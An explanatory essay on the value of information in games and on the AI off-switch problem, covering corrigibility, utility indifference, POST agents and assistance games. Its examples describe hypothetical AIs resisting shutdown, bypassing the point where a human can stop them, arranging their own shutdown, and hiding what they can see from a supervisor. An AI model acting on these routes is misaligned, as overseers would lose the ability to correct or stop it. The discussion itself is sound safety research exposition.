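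Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that public information in zero-sum games can have almost any pattern of effects. As the information becomes more detailed, it can help a player, then hurt them, then help them again. But when only one player in a zero-sum game receives the information, more detail never lowers that player's payoff. So being the only one to become better informed can hurt a player only if the players' interests are neither fully shared nor fully opposed, like those of the two firms.

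### Outsiders and small changes

If information can raise some payoffs and lower others, someone who controls it can influence a game without playing in it. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies such an outsider, called a "maven", who knows something relevant to the players and decides what to tell them. The paper defines the "inducible set" as all the outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by passing on information, and uses this set to give a formula for the value of the maven's knowledge.

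Suppose that in the card game a maven has seen the card and the players haven't. Player 2 would pay up to $1 to be the only player told, because that raises Player 2's payoff from $3 to $4. But Player 1 would pay up to $2 to prevent it, because it would cut Player 1's payoff from $3 to $1. The maven can therefore earn more by selling silence to Player 1 than by selling the card's colour to Player 2. The maven can profit this way without distorting anything, though a real informant with a stake in the result might also distort the information.

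Most of the examples so far compare knowing nothing with knowing everything. Bertschinger and colleagues instead ask what happens when an observation becomes slightly more or less noisy. Let θ be the numbers that describe the noise, V a player's expected payoff in a given equilibrium, and f the amount of information the player receives. For a small change δθ in the noise, they define the value of information as the change in payoff per unit of information:

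value = ⟨grad V, δθ⟩ / ⟨grad f, δθ⟩

The top line is the change in V that δθ produces, and the bottom line is the change in f. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game this value is negative for some small change, unless something limits how the noise can change. V and f usually increase fastest in different directions, so some changes increase f and reduce V.

This case against information is weaker than its apparent generality suggests, because the function f puts all information on a single scale, such as the number of bits an observation conveys about the world. A change can increase that total by adding detail about something useless while blurring something useful. A racing tipster who became much better at spotting losers and slightly worse at spotting winners might convey more information in total but be less useful for a particular bet.

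The result therefore also covers single decision-makers and zero-sum games. It doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which concerns only changes that add noise to an existing observation. It also doesn't show that other players' reactions make information harmful in almost every game.

Their simulations of a simplified duopoly bear more directly on those reactions. The follower sees the leader's choice through a noisy channel, and more information can help or hurt the follower depending on how noisy the channel is to begin with, even in the same equilibrium. The leader and follower can both gain, both lose, or either can gain while the other loses. So a player can lose from a partial improvement in information as well as from going from no information to perfect information, and a little information is not always safer than a lot.

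The paper also gives an exact condition for a small change to leave every player less informed and better off. Hiding the card from both players in the card game is a large change of this kind, and it raises each player's payoff from $2 to $3.

### An operator who halts an AI to steer it

None of these games includes an off switch, so here is a made-up one that does. An AI schedules deliveries for the owner of a warehouse. Plan A sends the goods out overnight, which is best for the owner. Plan B sends them out during the day, which is easier for the operator on duty. The operator can halt the AI for an hour. After a halt, plan A fails because the night vans leave without the goods, while plan B still works but runs late. The AI's payoff is the owner's profit, and the operator cares about her own convenience:

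| AI's plan | Operator doesn't halt | Operator halts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep plan A | AI 3, operator 2 | AI 0, operator 0 |
| Move to plan B | AI 2, operator 4 | AI 1, operator 3 |

Suppose first that the AI must choose a plan before it can learn whether the operator has halted it. Halting lowers the operator's payoff under either plan, from 2 to 0 under plan A and from 4 to 3 under plan B, so she never halts. The AI expects this, keeps plan A and gets 3.

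Now suppose the AI learns whether the operator has halted it before it chooses a plan. If she hasn't, it keeps plan A. If she has, plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 1, so it switches to plan B. The operator can predict this. She gets 2 if she leaves the AI alone and 3 if she halts it, so she halts it, and the AI's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

The AI is in the same position as the firm that watches its rival. If the operator were going to halt anyway, knowing about it would add 1 to the payoff of an AI that would otherwise have kept plan A. But she halts only because she expects the AI to respond, and the halt lowers the AI's payoff by 3.

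The halt also leaves both players worse off than if the AI moved to plan B without being halted, since they get 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 4. The AI could offer to move to plan B, but without a halt it does better with plan A, so the operator has no reason to trust the offer.

A slightly more reliable message can cut the AI's payoff by more than half. Suppose news of a halt reaches the AI in time with probability q, and the AI keeps plan A unless it hears of one. Halting is then worth 3q to the operator, and leaving the AI alone is worth 2. If q is below two-thirds, she never halts and the AI still gets 3. If q is above two-thirds, she halts often enough that the AI can no longer take silence to mean there was no halt. In the resulting equilibrium, both choose partly at random and the AI gets at most 1.25.

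In this example, unlike in the off-switch game, the operator and the AI want different things, and the AI still has a choice to make after the halt. In the off-switch game, the human and the AI receive the same payoff, and the AI has no further choice once the human has answered a proposal.

The numbers measure the AI's payoff, which here stands for the owner's profit, not for safety. In both versions, the operator can halt the AI and the AI can't prevent it. The only difference is whether the AI finds out in time to adjust its plan. The operator in the table never halts the AI to prevent an accident, which is the main reason to have an off switch.

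An AI with this payoff would give up as much as 2 to avoid hearing about halts. The example is therefore a good reason not to make the owner's profit an AI's only goal, but it doesn't show that an AI should be blind to its off switch.

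## The case that the harm comes from being known to be informed

The warehouse AI's payoff fell by 2 once it could see a halt in time to react and the operator knew that it could. Neyman objects to the standard examples of harmful information because they combine these two changes. They compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which everybody knows that a player is ignorant and one in which everybody knows that the player is informed, so they can't isolate the effect of the information itself.

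### One game instead of two

Neyman instead embeds both situations in one larger game. He proves that a player in this game cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. The other players must learn nothing new, including whether the player is informed.

One way to build such a game from the card game is to let a lottery decide whether Player 1 sees the card. Player 2 knows the odds of the lottery but not its result. Suppose Player 1 names the true colour after seeing the card and otherwise guesses at random. If the chance of seeing it is λ, Player 2 gets $2 by copying Player 1's guess and an average of 3 × (1 − λ) dollars by contradicting it. So Player 2 contradicts when λ is below one-third and copies when it is above. Player 1 then expects:

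| Chance that Player 1 has seen the card | If Player 1 hasn't | If Player 1 has |
|---|---|---|
| Below one-third | $3 | $6 |
| Above one-third | $2 | $2 |

In each row, Player 1 does at least as well when informed as when ignorant. Good's theorem applies here because Player 2 can't react to a lottery result they haven't seen, so Player 1 can treat Player 2's reply as fixed.

The harm appears only when comparing one row with the other, and it occurs even if Player 1 hasn't looked. Once Player 2's suspicion passes one-third, the payoff to an ignorant Player 1 falls from $3 to $2. The usual version of the example compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, which makes the information look responsible for a loss that suspicion alone would have caused.

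### What secrecy is worth

Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, distinguish three kinds of information. Information is public if both players receive it, private if one receives it and both know this, and secret if one receives it and the other doesn't suspect. They study games in which the players disagree about the odds. In these games, private information can lower the informed player's payoff, but secret information always raises it.

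The two main examples so far fit this pattern. If Player 1 sees the card in secret, Player 2 still contradicts, and Player 1 gets $6 instead of $3. If the warehouse AI can see halts but the operator thinks it can't, she has no reason to halt it, so it keeps plan A and gets 3, the same as if it couldn't see halts. If she halted it by accident on one day in fifty, secretly seeing those halts would raise its average payoff from 2.94 to 2.96.

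A textbook example by the economist Martin Osborne shows all three payoffs in one game. Player 2 chooses between a safe option and two gambles, one of which succeeds in each of two equally likely states. Player 1 can cooperate, which pays Player 1 2 if Player 2 plays safe and 0 otherwise, or opt out, which always pays 1. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 gets 2 from the safe option, 3 from the right gamble and 0 from the wrong one. If Player 1 opts out, Player 2 gets a third of those amounts. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, discusses the first two versions below, and Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, adds the third:

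| What Player 2 knows | Player 1's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the state | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| The state, and Player 1 is aware of it | Opt out | 1 | 1 |
| The state, in secret | Cooperate | 0 | 3 |

Osborne says that a player may be worse off if "the other players know that she has more information". The last row also shows that Player 2's secret harms Player 1. Player 2 gains 1 and Player 1 loses 2, because Player 1 cooperates due to a false belief. Similarly, in the card game, when Player 1 looks in secret and collects $6, Player 2 gets nothing.

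Liu shows that even secret information can hurt a player who has only a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst case in that range. Suppose such a player holds a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and knows only that the chance of some unrelated event is between 10% and 90%. The player then learns whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the event happened, or that it landed tails and the event didn't. If they match, the chance of heads is now the same as the chance of the event, so it could be anything from 10% to 90%. The range is the same if they don't match. Either way, the player now values the ticket at 10 cents instead of 50. So the lottery argument, like Good's theorem, requires players who work with exact probabilities.

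### Opponents, allies and people in between

In a zero-sum game, learning more can't reduce the payoff that a player can guarantee, so it does no harm if the opponent knows that the player has learned more, as long as the opponent doesn't get the information too.

Suppose a hider and a seeker play a hundred rounds with two boxes. One lid is stuck throughout, and only the seeker knows which. In each round the hider puts a dollar in one box and the seeker picks a box, winning the dollar if it is there and the lid opens. They settle up at the end, so until then the hider sees only which boxes the seeker picks. A seeker who always picks the working box expects 50 cents in the first round. The hider learns from that pick which box works and puts every later dollar in the other one, so the seeker wins nothing more. A seeker who picks at random, as if ignorant, expects 25 cents in every round, or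 $25 in total.

The seeker's knowledge is worth very little in a long game, but its value can't be negative. In *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) prove that when one player gets information at the start of a game like this, Blackwell's ranking of sources by garbling holds for that player over the long run, just as it does for a single decision-maker. *Using or Hiding Private Information?* tested simple games of this type in the laboratory. The information's value didn't always match the theory, but it was never negative, and it fell as the number of rounds rose.

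A theorem that Pęski proved in 2008, and that Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel later generalized, covers changes to both players' information at once. It is easiest to state when the state of the world is the only thing that links the two players' observations. A new information structure is then at least as good for a player in every zero-sum game exactly when two conditions hold:

- the player's old observation is a garbling of their new one
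- the opponent's new observation is a garbling of their old one

So a player wants to see more and wants the opponent to see less, even though both of them know who sees what.

Information has such regular effects in zero-sum games that researchers can use these games to compare information structures. Gossner and Mertens (2020), in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that two ways of informing the players give the same value in every zero-sum game only if they are equivalent as information. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) measures the distance between two structures as the most that replacing one with the other can change the value of any zero-sum game with payoffs of limited size. The measure would work less well in other games, where "better information may worsen a player's strategic position".

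For the off switch, this means that the human's aims matter as much as what she knows about the AI. We can keep the AI's payoffs from the halt example and change only what the operator wants:

| What the operator wants | AI can't see halts | AI can see halts, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's profit | 3 | 3 |
| Her own convenience | 3 | 1 |
| To ruin the owner | 1 | 1 |

An operator who wants the owner to profit never halts the AI, since halting lowers the profit under both plans. A saboteur always halts it for the same reason, and the AI does best to move to plan B whether or not it can see the halt. Only the operator who wants an easier shift acts differently when the AI can see halts. The saboteur is still the worst operator to have if the AI can't see halts, but being able to see her halts doesn't make the AI worse off.

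The danger Neyman identifies therefore comes from humans who are neither full allies nor full opponents, which probably describes most people who will use an AI.

### Which comparison to make

People who defend the usual examples can accept Neyman's theorem and reply that players often do know who is informed, in which case the choice is between two games. In Liu's setup of Osborne's example, Player 2 first chooses whether to play ignorant or openly informed. The ignorant version is worth 2 to Player 2 and the informed version 1, so Player 2 should turn down free information.

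Wheeler and Liu both trace this to what decision theorists call act-state dependence, where an act changes the probabilities of the circumstances that determine its payoff. Here, looking openly changes what Player 1 will do. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* made the same point earlier, that a competitor is part of the environment and may change when a player runs an experiment on another part of it.

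Some evidence suggests that the open comparison predicts what people earn. Theory predicts that two bidders who value an item equally, and both know it, will compete until neither makes a profit. If they don't know each other's valuations, they should bid less and make some profit. Jamison and Karlan, in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, ran such auctions and found that the bidders without this information did earn more.

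Neyman and his critics agree on all the payoffs but disagree about which change to call the "value of information". Neyman's comparison suits a player deciding whether to peek when nobody will find out. The older comparison suits anyone who openly decides what a player can see, such as the designer who decides whether to connect the warehouse AI to the halt button. If the operator will know about the connection, the designer should expect a payoff of 1, not 3.

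### Promising to ignore the signal

If the harm comes from how others expect an informed player to react, the player can try to change that expectation. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves that having more information is formally equivalent to having more strategies. An AI that sees halts can do anything a blind one can, and can also react to the halts. Being hurt by information is therefore a case of being hurt by extra options. The economist Thomas Schelling made that idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down.

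The warehouse AI could commit to keeping plan A even after a halt. Halting would then be worth 0 to the operator and leaving the AI alone 2, so she would leave it alone and the AI would get 3 again.

A player can also commit not to receive the signal. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested this with a bargaining game. In such games, two people each demand a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than the total. If the second person sees that the first has demanded 90%, they can do no better than ask for the remaining 10%, so the first has good reason to demand 90%. A second person who openly refuses to look removes that reason. Participants learned to make this commitment when it was in their interest, but only after a substantial time.

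A player who commits to ignoring a signal gives up the information it carries. Suppose that on one day in a hundred the operator halts the AI because the night road has flooded, and that keeping plan A would then send the vans into the water at a loss of 300. Over a hundred days, an AI committed to plan A earns 297 on the ordinary days and loses 300 on the flood day, for a total of −3. An AI that reacts to every halt earns only 1 a day, because the operator halts it daily for her own convenience, but its total is 100. The commitment is better only if the loss in a flood is below about 197.

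The AI commits only to keeping the same plan after a halt, and it still lets the operator halt it. A commitment to override her would be far more dangerous, and she might need the switch for emergencies much worse than a flooded road.

### How much an AI can keep secret

An AI's developers can inspect it, run it on any input and rerun it with one detail changed. They could show the warehouse AI a thousand simulated halts and record when it changes its plan. They can't do this to a human employee, because they can't reset the employee's memory between trials. How an AI responds to a signal is therefore likely to be known, or at least easy to discover, so the AI will seldom learn something in secret.

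The operator may not have the developers' access, but she can experiment. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI can see halts. Trying one halt gives her 0.3 on average that day, compared with 2 for leaving the AI alone, so the experiment lowers her average payoff that day by 1.7. If the AI does react, she gains 1 on every later day by halting it again, which at a 10% chance averages 0.1 a day. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if she expects to work with the AI for more than 17 days afterwards, even though she would not halt it in a single encounter.

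The AI could protect its secret by ignoring her test, much as the seeker pretends not to know which lid is stuck. That would lower its payoff by 1 on the day of the test. The AI would also be hiding what it can see from the person who supervises it, which is a bad behavior to build into a machine that people want to be able to switch off. Commitment is a much better way for an AI to avoid the harm than hiding what it can see.

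Openness also makes commitment easier. The follower in the duopoly had no way to prove that it would make 4 units whatever it saw. A developer can fix how an AI responds to halts, let the operator test it and publish the results. Such tests are weaker than proof, because an AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and testers will miss some situations. The commitment also lasts only until the developer changes the AI's response. If the developer could profit by quietly restoring the old response, the operator has as little reason to trust the commitment as the leader had to trust the follower.

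A response that people can inspect can still be more selective than ignoring every halt. The AI could keep plan A after an unexplained halt but switch to plan B if a flood gauge confirmed the danger. It would then earn 298 over the same hundred days, provided the operator couldn't tamper with the gauge. But this protects the owner only from dangers that can be confirmed without relying on the operator's word, and people want an off switch partly for dangers that nothing else will detect.

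## The case that deference should not depend on what the signal is worth

An AI that waits for a flood gauge to confirm the danger obeys an order to halt only when it sees a reason to. Some researchers think this defeats the purpose of an off switch, because people need the switch most when the AI's own judgement has failed. These researchers want the AI to stop whether or not the order gives it any information. They call such an AI corrigible, a term that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in *Corrigibility* (2015) for a system that cooperates with its creators' corrections even though most goals give it a reason to resist them.

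### An AI that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI that defers out of ignorance will do so only temporarily, a difficulty they call the problem of fully updated deference. The argument has five steps:

1. The AI defers because the human's decision tells it something about U that it doesn't know.
2. This requires a link between what people do and what they want, and the AI can use the same link to learn by watching them.
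3. The more it learns, the less any single decision can tell it, until no decision would change its plan.
4. From then on it gains nothing by deferring, and it expects to lose if people sometimes answer wrongly.
5. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown from the start, because staying on lets it finish learning and then act on what it knows.

Designers can't avoid the problem by making human behaviour uninformative, because the AI would then have no reason to defer in the first place.

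Suppose Rob gradually learns what Alice likes. Her answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer is equally likely whatever the hotel is worth to her:

| Rob's belief about U | Gain from a truthful answer | Rob stops obeying if more than this share of answers is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 75 | 0 | 0% |

Strategic answers count as wrong answers here. Suppose Alice rejects one good hotel in twenty to steer Rob towards a chain where she collects points, and Rob knows only that about 5% of her answers are unreliable. Rob will stop obeying her at the second stage, when there is still a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, so he will ignore her honest refusals too.

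If Rob's beliefs are correct, none of this hurts Alice. The worry is that an AI may finish learning and still be wrong, because it can only choose among the possibilities its designers gave it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It has a reason to consult people until it knows the colour. After that, their objections to the paperclips can't teach it anything it considers relevant. Soares and colleagues describe an AI told to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

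Gleave gives a milder case in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022). An AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it may decide you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

More observation doesn't always help an AI learn a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action would be best under either of two goals, an AI that doesn't expect people to teach it can't become certain from that action which goal the person has.

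### When the AI's model of people is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what a mistaken model does to the off switch. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's main example, an AI can choose a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan whose value depends on which of two equally likely preferences the human has. Only she knows which it is. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has corrupted the AI's record of what the outcomes are worth, a possibility the AI doesn't consider:

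| Human's preference | True value of the risky plan | Value according to a faulty AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | −50 | 54 |

A faulty AI always takes the risky plan, because it values that plan at 2 or 54 and the safe one at 1. In 5% of games this leads to the loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't expect more than −0.6 however she chooses her recommendations.

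Letting the human recommend shutdown, which is worth 0, doesn't help once the AI has started the risky plan. A faulty AI believes no well-informed person would stop it at that point, so it treats the recommendation as a mistake.

Now suppose the AI is hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the AI starts the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected payoff is 0.9.

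But the hard-coding fails if the AI can bypass the point where the human can stop it. A faulty AI will do so, because it expects her to order a shutdown by mistake now and then. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down doesn't work either, because a working AI would then shut down too and she would get nothing from it. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system, in an AI that has no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it.

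Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is true, but an off switch is meant for cases where someone has made such a mistake, so it is a serious weakness if the same mistake can also disable the switch.

### When asking has a cost

Freedman and Gleave keep the AI's model correct and change the rules of the off-switch game instead. They first extend the game to 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth 1, and let the AI choose whether to obey an order to shut off. If the AI proposes the bad action first and the human tells it to shut off, it would obey if there were only one round. But with 99 rounds left, in which it could still earn up to 99, it does better to sit idle for the rest of the round than to shut off, and then propose the other action in the next round.

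Adding a third possible answer, "wait", fixes this. The human can use it to reject one proposal without ending the game, so if she orders the AI to shut off, it can infer that she has no use for its other proposals either.

They then assume that answering a question takes the human some trouble. As with the hotel bookings, the AI should stop asking once an answer is worth less than that trouble, so it stops deferring before it has finished learning.

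The obvious remedies conflict. People make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans, which gives the AI more reason to ignore their judgment. If it asks about small steps instead, it has to ask many more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but nearly useless.

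They don't conclude that assistance games are dangerous. The disobedient AIs in their examples usually pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. An AI that doesn't ask before every action may still shut off when someone tells it to.

### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) offers the oldest alternative. It imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This threat doesn't make the AI behave, because the AI can try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore proposed making the AI indifferent to the outcome that the person controls.

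Soares and colleagues study a version with a shutdown button. The AI takes an action a, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI then acts again. Let N be the AI's payoff from its normal goal and S its payoff from a goal of shutting down safely. The AI maximizes:

- N, if nobody presses the button
- S + f(a), if somebody does

For an action a, the correction f(a) is the average of N when nobody presses the button minus the average of S when somebody does. Suppose that after some action, carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. Without a correction, the AI would try to keep the button from shutting it down. With a flat bonus of 20 for shutting down, it would try to get someone to press the button. A correction of 10 makes the two outcomes worth the same, and because f is recalculated for each action, they stay equal whatever the AI does first.

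The AI therefore won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. After a press it pursues S, since f(a) is already fixed and can't affect its choice. Its willingness to stop doesn't depend on what it believes about human preferences or on what it learns about them from the press.

This indifference also gives some protection against strategic humans. If the warehouse AI were indifferent, the operator couldn't make it adopt plan B by threatening to halt it, because it wouldn't sacrifice any profit to avoid a halt. But it also wouldn't spend anything to keep a thief away from the button, and it would stop if the thief pressed it.

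Soares and colleagues found two worse problems. Until someone presses the button, the AI acts as if nobody ever will, so it won't make any effort to keep the button working. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, it also won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines stop when the AI is shut down.

The other problem is that the AI can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to it on heads and 0 on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the average of N when the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction also gives the AI 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

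Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a satisfactory solution, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. Some proposals made in between claim partial success. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that an added safety layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", but warns that hostile forces may be strong enough to break it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to turn almost any goal into one that accepts changes. The new goal uses the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent changes without giving anything up. This is meant to leave the AI with nothing to gain by actually preventing them.

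### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that ordinary indifference is too fragile. If an AI is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, slightly improving the long one makes the AI prefer it, and the AI may then resist shutdown. Thornley wants the AI to lack a preference between the two even after such improvements.

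People sometimes have preferences like this. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them. Economists call such preferences incomplete, and no single utility scale can represent them.

Thornley proposes training AIs to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is roughly the AI's whole life up to shutdown. The AI may prefer one ten-day life to another, but it never prefers a ten-day life to a one-day life or the reverse. In practice, it chooses between lives of different lengths at random.

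Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and will run for one day if it is shut down and ten days if it isn't. It can block its off switch by giving up one paperclip. An ordinary paperclip maximizer would do so to gain nine more days of production. Under POST and some further conditions, the AI compares only lives of equal length. Blocking the switch leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether it runs for one day or ten, so it leaves the switch alone. This works even though the AI's goal is terrible and it has no doubts about it.

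Some economists and philosophers object that agents with incomplete preferences can be led through a series of trades and end up paying for something they could have had for free. An AI might complete its preferences to prevent this. Thornley replies that the AI does not need to, because it can avoid the problem by making a plan at the start and sticking to it.

Developers train the AI by rewarding it less for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown and by hiding its earlier choices from it, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on four language models, which could then give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in conventionally trained models, and 17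 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown offered little gain. These results are encouraging but far from a guarantee, and the models were answering questions about shutdown instead of facing it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the AI gives up too much. In one example, a simulated agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. A conventional agent presses the button when this lets it collect more coins. An agent that is fully neutral about the length of its life presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a million coins.

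Neutrality protects the AI from threats of permanent shutdown, but the warehouse operator's halt lasts only an hour. If the halt doesn't change the length of the AI's life, POST allows the AI to care about it as much as any profit-maximizer would, so the operator can still use halts to get plan B.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. The AI has five objectives, in order of priority:

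1. propose actions and wait for the human's answer
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid side effects that are hard to reverse
5. do the task well

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and bypassing the human scores −1, so bypassing her instead of waiting lowers the sum by 2α₁. The most the AI could gain from lying, side effects and the task together is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the largest absolute value the task payoff can take. Nayebi sets α₁ high enough that the loss is always greater than this gain.

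Rob would then ask Alice about every hotel, even when he was certain she would like it and when her error rate meant that asking would do more harm than good on average. Nayebi proves that the AI waits regardless of what each player knows or how error-prone the human is. If developers train the objectives into the AI imperfectly, the bound on the chance of a violation rises in proportion to the error in training.

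Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can still do harm, because it does whatever the human allows. To show that the human benefits on average, Nayebi must assume that stopping the AI isn't harmful on average and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she stops every action that looks worse than shutdown given what she knows.

A strategic human may not be vigilant in this sense. If stopping is worth 0, as in the off-switch game, she can at worst make the AI useless by rejecting good proposals, but she can make it harmful by approving bad ones. She can also steer the AI by always rejecting plan A. If the AI knows she will do this, it will propose plan B, the best plan she will allow. Ranked deference therefore gives the warehouse operator more influence than the halt button did.

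*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. According to the paper, nobody has yet solved the problem of designing an AI that accepts legitimate correction but resists misuse. The distinction would exclude the thief but not the operator, who is authorized to press the button and does so for bad reasons.

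Soares and colleagues had earlier criticized the related approach of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the switch. They argued that a penalty leaves the AI's reason to resist in place, so the AI will search for ways to resist that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's weights ensure that the task can't outweigh deference, but the AI may still find ways to influence the human that its measures of truthfulness and side effects don't detect. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is training those measures to be accurate.

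### The reply from assistance games

Supporters of assistance games object that unconditional obedience discards useful information. If an AI stops only because it must, it has no reason to find out what was wrong. It could cancel tonight's hotel and propose the same one tomorrow. In an assistance game, the AI uses the human's refusal to decide what to propose next. The objection still allows a design in which the AI always stops and then treats the order as evidence about what to do later. Carey thinks an assistance game could include such a shutdown module.

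Obeying a plainly mistaken order can also hurt the person who gives it. Soares and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an AI is running heavy machinery when someone presses the button. Stopping immediately may endanger people nearby, but making the site safe first means working for hours or days after the order. Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable and would prefer an AI that asks when it has real doubts, provided those doubts match the evidence. Gleave expects practical systems to need some of both approaches.

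Thorstad challenges the idea that a well-informed AI would ignore an order to stop. If people urgently tell an AI to shut down, their order is new evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An AI that cared about human preferences should take this evidence into account, however confident it was before. Thorstad compares such an AI to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

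When the operator is strategic, a halt is weaker evidence that a plan is catastrophic, but it is still evidence. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would be catastrophic and the operator always halts those. If she never halts any others, a halt proves that the plan is catastrophic. If she also halts a tenth of the harmless ones for her own convenience, the chance of catastrophe given a halt is only about 1 in 1,000. An AI that weighed this correctly would still stop if the harm from a catastrophe were more than about 1,000 times the benefit of finishing a harmless plan. Carey's faulty AI would carry on, because its model doesn't include the possibility of catastrophe.

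## When the human's aims differ from the AI's

An AI learns less from a halt if the operator sometimes presses the button for her own convenience. How much less it learns depends on her bias, the gap between her payoff and the AI's.

The human's aims can differ from the AI's even if developers build the AI to help. The person at the switch may bear costs that the AI's objective leaves out, as the warehouse operator does. The AI may serve several people, and what is best for the group may not be best for any one of them. Or the developers may have specified the AI's objective wrongly, in which case the human's aims are the correct ones.

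Microsoft's chatbot Tay had more than one of these problems. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users, and pranksters trained it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that Tay's makers mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted to be entertained. The users also disagreed about what was entertaining, and the pranksters prevailed by sending many extreme messages.

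### Advice from someone who wants more

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and don't directly reduce the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender's aims differ from the receiver's, in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

Their standard example is easiest to follow with money. A manager knows how much her project needs, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. A finance director sets the budget without knowing this figure. The director wants the budget to match the need, and the manager wants it to be $10,000 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they want.

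The manager can't usefully name a figure. If the director believed her, she would add 10 to the true one (all figures are in thousands). If the director subtracted 10 to correct for this, she would add 20, and so on. But she can still say whether the project is "small" or "large". In equilibrium, "small" means a need below 30 and gets a budget of 15, while "large" means 30 or more and gets 65. A manager whose project needs 20 would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she admits it is small. The boundary is at 30 because a manager whose project needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is halfway between the two budgets.

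Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibrium messages always take this form: the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. As the bias grows, fewer intervals are possible:

| Manager's bias | Most intervals she can distinguish | Share of an honest report's value that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 81% |
| 10 | 2 | 63% |
| 20 | 2 | 27% |
| 25 or more | 1 | 0% |

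The last column measures how much the message reduces the director's average loss, compared with how much an honest figure would reduce it. It describes the most informative equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the manager says anything at all and the director ignores it.

The manager's bias hurts her too. With a bias of 10, the director's average loss is 308 and the manager's is 408. If she could commit to telling the truth, the director would lose nothing and she would lose only 100. She would make that commitment before she learned what the project needed, but afterwards she would want to break it.

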